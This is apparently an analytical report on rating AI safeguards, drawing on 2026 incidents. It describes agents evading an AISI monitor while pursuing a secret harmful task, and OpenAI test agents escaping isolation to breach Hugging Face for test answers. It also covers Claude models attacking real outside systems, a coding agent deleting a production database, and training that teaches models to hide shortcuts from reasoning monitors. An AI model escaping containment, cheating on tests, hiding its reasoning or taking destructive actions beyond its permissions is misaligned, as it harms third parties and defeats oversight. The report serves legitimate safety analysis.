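On 23 November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a study of how much a safeguard's score depends on the test. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. The safeguard was a monitor, an AI system that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and flags anything harmful. The monitor, which is no longer in use, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent ran on a smaller open model, Qwen 3.8 27B, and worked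 through 30 routine cloud-computing tasks. AISI also gave the agent a secret harmful task, such as turning off two-factor authentication, and told it to avoid detection.

The monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of successful harmful actions under standard attacks, and up to 23% when the researchers prepared the attacks better.

If the company replaced the invoice agent's two controls with a monitor like this one, a miss rate of 0.5% would reduce the agent's $5 million inherent risk to a residual risk of $25,000, well inside the low tier. At a miss rate of 23%, the residual risk would be $1.15 million, which falls in the high tier. A rule based only on residual risk could therefore put the same agent in the low or the high tier, depending on which test the company ran.

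The 23% figure is the worst result for one retired monitor. Most people who email fake invoices won't prepare as carefully as AISI's researchers did, so the lower figure may be about right for clumsy fraud. But a control rating means little unless the assessor also records how hard the testers tried to get past the control.

Ratings can also go out of date even when the safeguard hasn't changed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on its pre-release tests of models, that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. One frontier agent typically monitors another, so a company that upgrades the monitored agent without retesting the monitor may be relying on an old score.

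Capability tests also become outdated. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range (a practice network for simulated attacks) that AISI had built. The range can still show that a model is capable enough to beat it, but it can't measure how much more capable the next model is.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses what the model can do in one set of chapters and tests the safeguards against misuse in another, much as a two-rating rule would. The safeguard tests cover the range of harmful requests and resistance to deliberate attack. The AISI result is a good reason to run both kinds of test, since a monitor that does well on ordinary attempts can still do badly against a prepared attacker.

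### Training on written reasoning

A control can also appear to improve while it gets worse. This could happen to a monitor that reads a model's reasoning if the developer has trained the model on that reasoning. Anthropic works hard to avoid such training because it is concerned that this teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning. However, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that several misconfigurations accidentally led to such training in a fraction of the company's runs.

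Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a better score. If a model's score drops when its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid that drop just as well by taking the shortcut without mentioning it as by not taking it.

Suppose the invoice agent skips a required check on 100 invoices a month, and its written reasoning mentions 90 of them. After training of this kind, it still skips 100 checks but mentions only 30. A monitor that reads the reasoning then reports two thirds fewer problems, so the company is likely to raise the control rating. It should lower the rating, because the share of skipped checks that the monitor can catch has fallen from 90% to 30%. The company could find the mistake by comparing the monitor's reports with the payment records, which don't depend on what the agent writes.

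In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, partly to make accidental training on reasoning less likely. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including broken tasks and tasks a model could cheat on.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack computer systems. It had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products, as it does when it measures capability.

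OpenAI relied on isolation to make this safe. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access and could connect to the outside only through an internal service for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

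Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about activity on OpenAI's own network. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

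OpenAI had received earlier warnings, which OpenAI's technical report on the incident sets out:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through the package service, and saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't have to stop.
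- On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day through a different flaw.

The last of these resembles the banks' habit of treating a repair as complete too early. OpenAI had fixed the particular flaws but hadn't shown that the service could contain a capable model.

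Security tools were therefore running and worked to some extent. The missing control was a monitor that reads each model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, such as internal coding agents and major training runs, and hadn't applied it to every run with tools. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

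The test also made trouble more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. Bad task design seems to have mattered a good deal here, though few tiering rules would count it as a risk factor.

Afterwards, OpenAI required the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is of the most serious kind and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the run. In June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

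OpenAI also put high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that one failure shouldn't be enough to let an agent out. The package service had been a poor basis for isolation because it was supposed to contain agents but also gave them a route out. OpenAI's report recommends multiple independent controls for every security objective.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in July, and a fuller assessment it published in September added a fourth incident. In all four, a Claude model doing a practice hacking exercise gained access to real systems belonging to outsiders.

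A misconfiguration left the exercises connected to the internet, although Anthropic assumed they were offline and told the models so in its instructions. The same outside partner, Irregular, had built all of the exercises. The earliest incident dates from January, so neither company noticed the problem for about six months.

The models did different things once they were online:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Its reasoning correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.
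- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they weren't.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.
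- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic's first search also missed some runs, and staff found the fourth incident only in August, while collecting records for METR to review.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. Anyone who rates a control by reading an agent's reasoning could make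 the same mistake.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a system that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a human. It also asks partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, state what is off limits, and confirm that each exercise has a solution.

Outside testers can have the same problem. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk tests, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most of its work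 around the start of October. Independent testing is still useful, but the tester's own controls need to be rated too.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, which sells software to car-rental companies, had a similar problem with permissions. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. The most detailed account is *9 seconds*, by a former financial regulator who writes as mhsu2112. It is provisional because the author reconstructed the events from public sources with the help of AI models, including a later version of the model involved.

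According to this account, PocketOS treated the agent as a development assistant that couldn't change live systems, but the agent had access to a credential that let it do so. The same deletion made the backups customers could see inaccessible, and the latest copy held elsewhere was about three months old. The company had misjudged both what the agent could reach and how independent its backups were. The chief executive made the loss public the next day.

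The same credential would have let a careless employee delete the database. The agent mainly made the accident faster, and no supervisor could have stepped in within nine seconds. The account's author recommends setting an agent's tier by what it could do if something foreseeable went wrong, regardless of how its owner labels it. On that basis, the PocketOS agent would have been at least one tier higher.

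In *The model may not be your biggest risk*, Lorica (2026) recommends giving each agent its own narrow, short-lived credentials. He also thinks most such controls are wasted on an agent that only reads and whose mistakes are easy to correct, which describes the notes agent fairly well.

### Which rating was too low

Anthropic's mistake was mostly to overrate a control. It knew that the exercises asked capable models to break into computers, but it relied on a setting nobody had checked to protect the rest of the internet. A rule that ignored the setting would probably have led to more testing, and a simple test of the connection would have revealed the fault.

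Even an inherent-only rule could have missed this risk, depending on how the assessor treated isolation. If inherent risk reflects what an agent's tools and credentials can reach, an agent in a sealed environment gets a low rating because it can reach nothing of value. Anthropic noted that a test range containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk" for this reason. The rating would then depend on isolation, a control that the rule is supposed to ignore. An assessor can avoid this by rating the agent as if it were not isolated.

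At PocketOS, the mistake was in the agent's permissions. A rule based on inherent risk alone would have put the agent in a high tier only if someone had checked what the credential could do rather than what the company meant the agent to do.

OpenAI overestimated how well its isolation would work. It also underestimated the model's capabilities, and so left out a layer of monitoring. A rule that bases the risk tier only on what an agent could do can't correct an underestimate of capability, because it uses that estimate as an input. The light monitoring that follows from a low estimate also makes the lab less likely to discover its mistake.

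One way to reduce this problem is to monitor every model that has tools until there is good evidence that it doesn't need monitoring. OpenAI's new requirement comes close to this, but it covers only models at least as capable as Sol, so it could still miss a model that OpenAI wrongly rates below Sol.

### Safeguards that held

The incidents make AI safeguards look worse than they are, because the labs had deliberately turned off many of the usual ones. Both labs later checked whether other safeguards would have worked.

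| Safeguard | What the lab tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions and software for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex | A new test modelled on the incident | Attacks on off-limits systems could fall to less than 1% of the earlier rate |
| OpenAI's automatic review of risky actions | Runs from the Hugging Face incident | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run |
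| OpenAI's expanded monitoring of reasoning | The Hugging Face incident | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| Cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's three main incidents | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters in Claude Code's automatic mode | The same three | Would have blocked two |
| Anthropic's new live monitors | The behaviour seen in the incidents | Caught it reliably |
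| Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors of reasoning | The same three | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the breach. That is better evidence than a good result from a monitor built afterwards, when the developers knew what to look for. But the labs ran these checks themselves, OpenAI calls some of its results preliminary, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it.

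The results suggest that a public product can be much safer than the same model during testing. The product's residual risk rating therefore shouldn't be applied to the test, where most of the controls that rating depends on are missing. OpenAI's requirement to contain a Critical model's unauthorised actions also covers internal development.

Shutdown was also fairly quick once people understood what was happening. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, the day it made the connection to Hugging Face, but did not stop all use of the research model until 25 July. Commonwealth Bank, by comparison, left money-laundering findings open for years. Shutdown works less well against fast damage. The Python repository's own security automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the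 15 systems had already run it.

Labs can also limit who gets a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. This limit doesn't depend on the model refusing anything, so it should still help if someone gets past the refusals. However, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

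### What nobody counts

There is no public database of losses caused by AI agents to compare with the ORX records. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents, but its entries are not loss records. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), for example, is an AI-generated summary that lists three affected organisations and dates the incidents from April, so it leaves out the January incident that Anthropic disclosed later. An analyst couldn't use entries like this to estimate how often agents cause losses or how large the losses are.

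The number of chances an agent had to cause harm is usually missing too, though Anthropic is a partial exception. Its first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access and found six that reached real systems, or about 1 in 23,500 runs. Its later search covered roughly 481 million records of many kinds and found seven such runs in total, or about 1 per 69 million records. Neither rate shows how likely an agent is to attack a real system when its isolation fails. That calculation should count only the runs in which the connection was actually open.

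Companies also largely decide what the public learns. If Anthropic hadn't searched its records and published the results, the organisations that had noticed nothing might never have found out. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill.

A bill in the US Congress would require developers to report some AI incidents, but not ones like these. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July. Developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as 10 or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model hiding its actions from monitors. The bill excludes events during structured testing, which would exempt both the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's four incidents. The sponsors cited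 the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, but they had drafted the bill before the breach was disclosed.

Companies that search their records less may have less to report, so they can look safer than companies that disclose more. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, published unusually detailed accounts.

### How AI controls differ from bank controls

Some of the failures resemble the one at UBS, where the people who received an alert didn't treat it as serious. OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue in June, and human reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

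However, AI models change much faster than most of the systems banks rate, so a loss record for one model is a weak guide to its successor. A bank may run the same payment software for a decade, which gives it time to collect losses and compare them with its ratings. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models in about seven months. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. All of the models called it a simulation before doing harm, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

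Attackers also adapt to AI safeguards, as fraudsters do to a bank's controls. But many of a bank's operational losses come from processing errors, which don't adapt when the bank adds a check. An AI agent can itself be the attacker, as in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents tried one route after another. When the attacker adapts, a long run of successful tests is weaker evidence than the zero-failure calculation suggests, because the next attempt may be unlike the earlier ones.

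The biggest difference may be that many companies depend on the same provider's safeguards. Suppose 10,000 companies run invoice agents behind one provider's fraud filter, and each has a 1% chance a year that the filter fails. If the failures were independent, about 100 companies would have one each year. If a single fault disables the filter for everyone, most years have no failures, but about once a century all 10,000 companies lose the filter together. The average number of failures a year is the same, but the record is much less informative. Five years without a failure would give the companies 50,000 failure-free company-years, but only five years of evidence about a shared fault.

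Sharing a filter also has advantages, because the provider can repair it for every customer at once and sees attacks across all of them, while a bank has to find and fix its own weak controls. But customers may not be able to test the filter or know when it changes. If an invoice agent's owner counts the filter as a control, the owner would need to hear about those changes to keep the agent's risk rating current.

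AI developers can keep a full record of what an agent did, return to a chosen moment, and run it again with different instructions or another safeguard. Bank investigators have no way to rerun UBS's trading desk in 2011 with the alerts going to the right supervisor. A lab that replays its agents' failures in this way can measure how much a control would have helped, provided that it also tries attacks it hasn't seen before.
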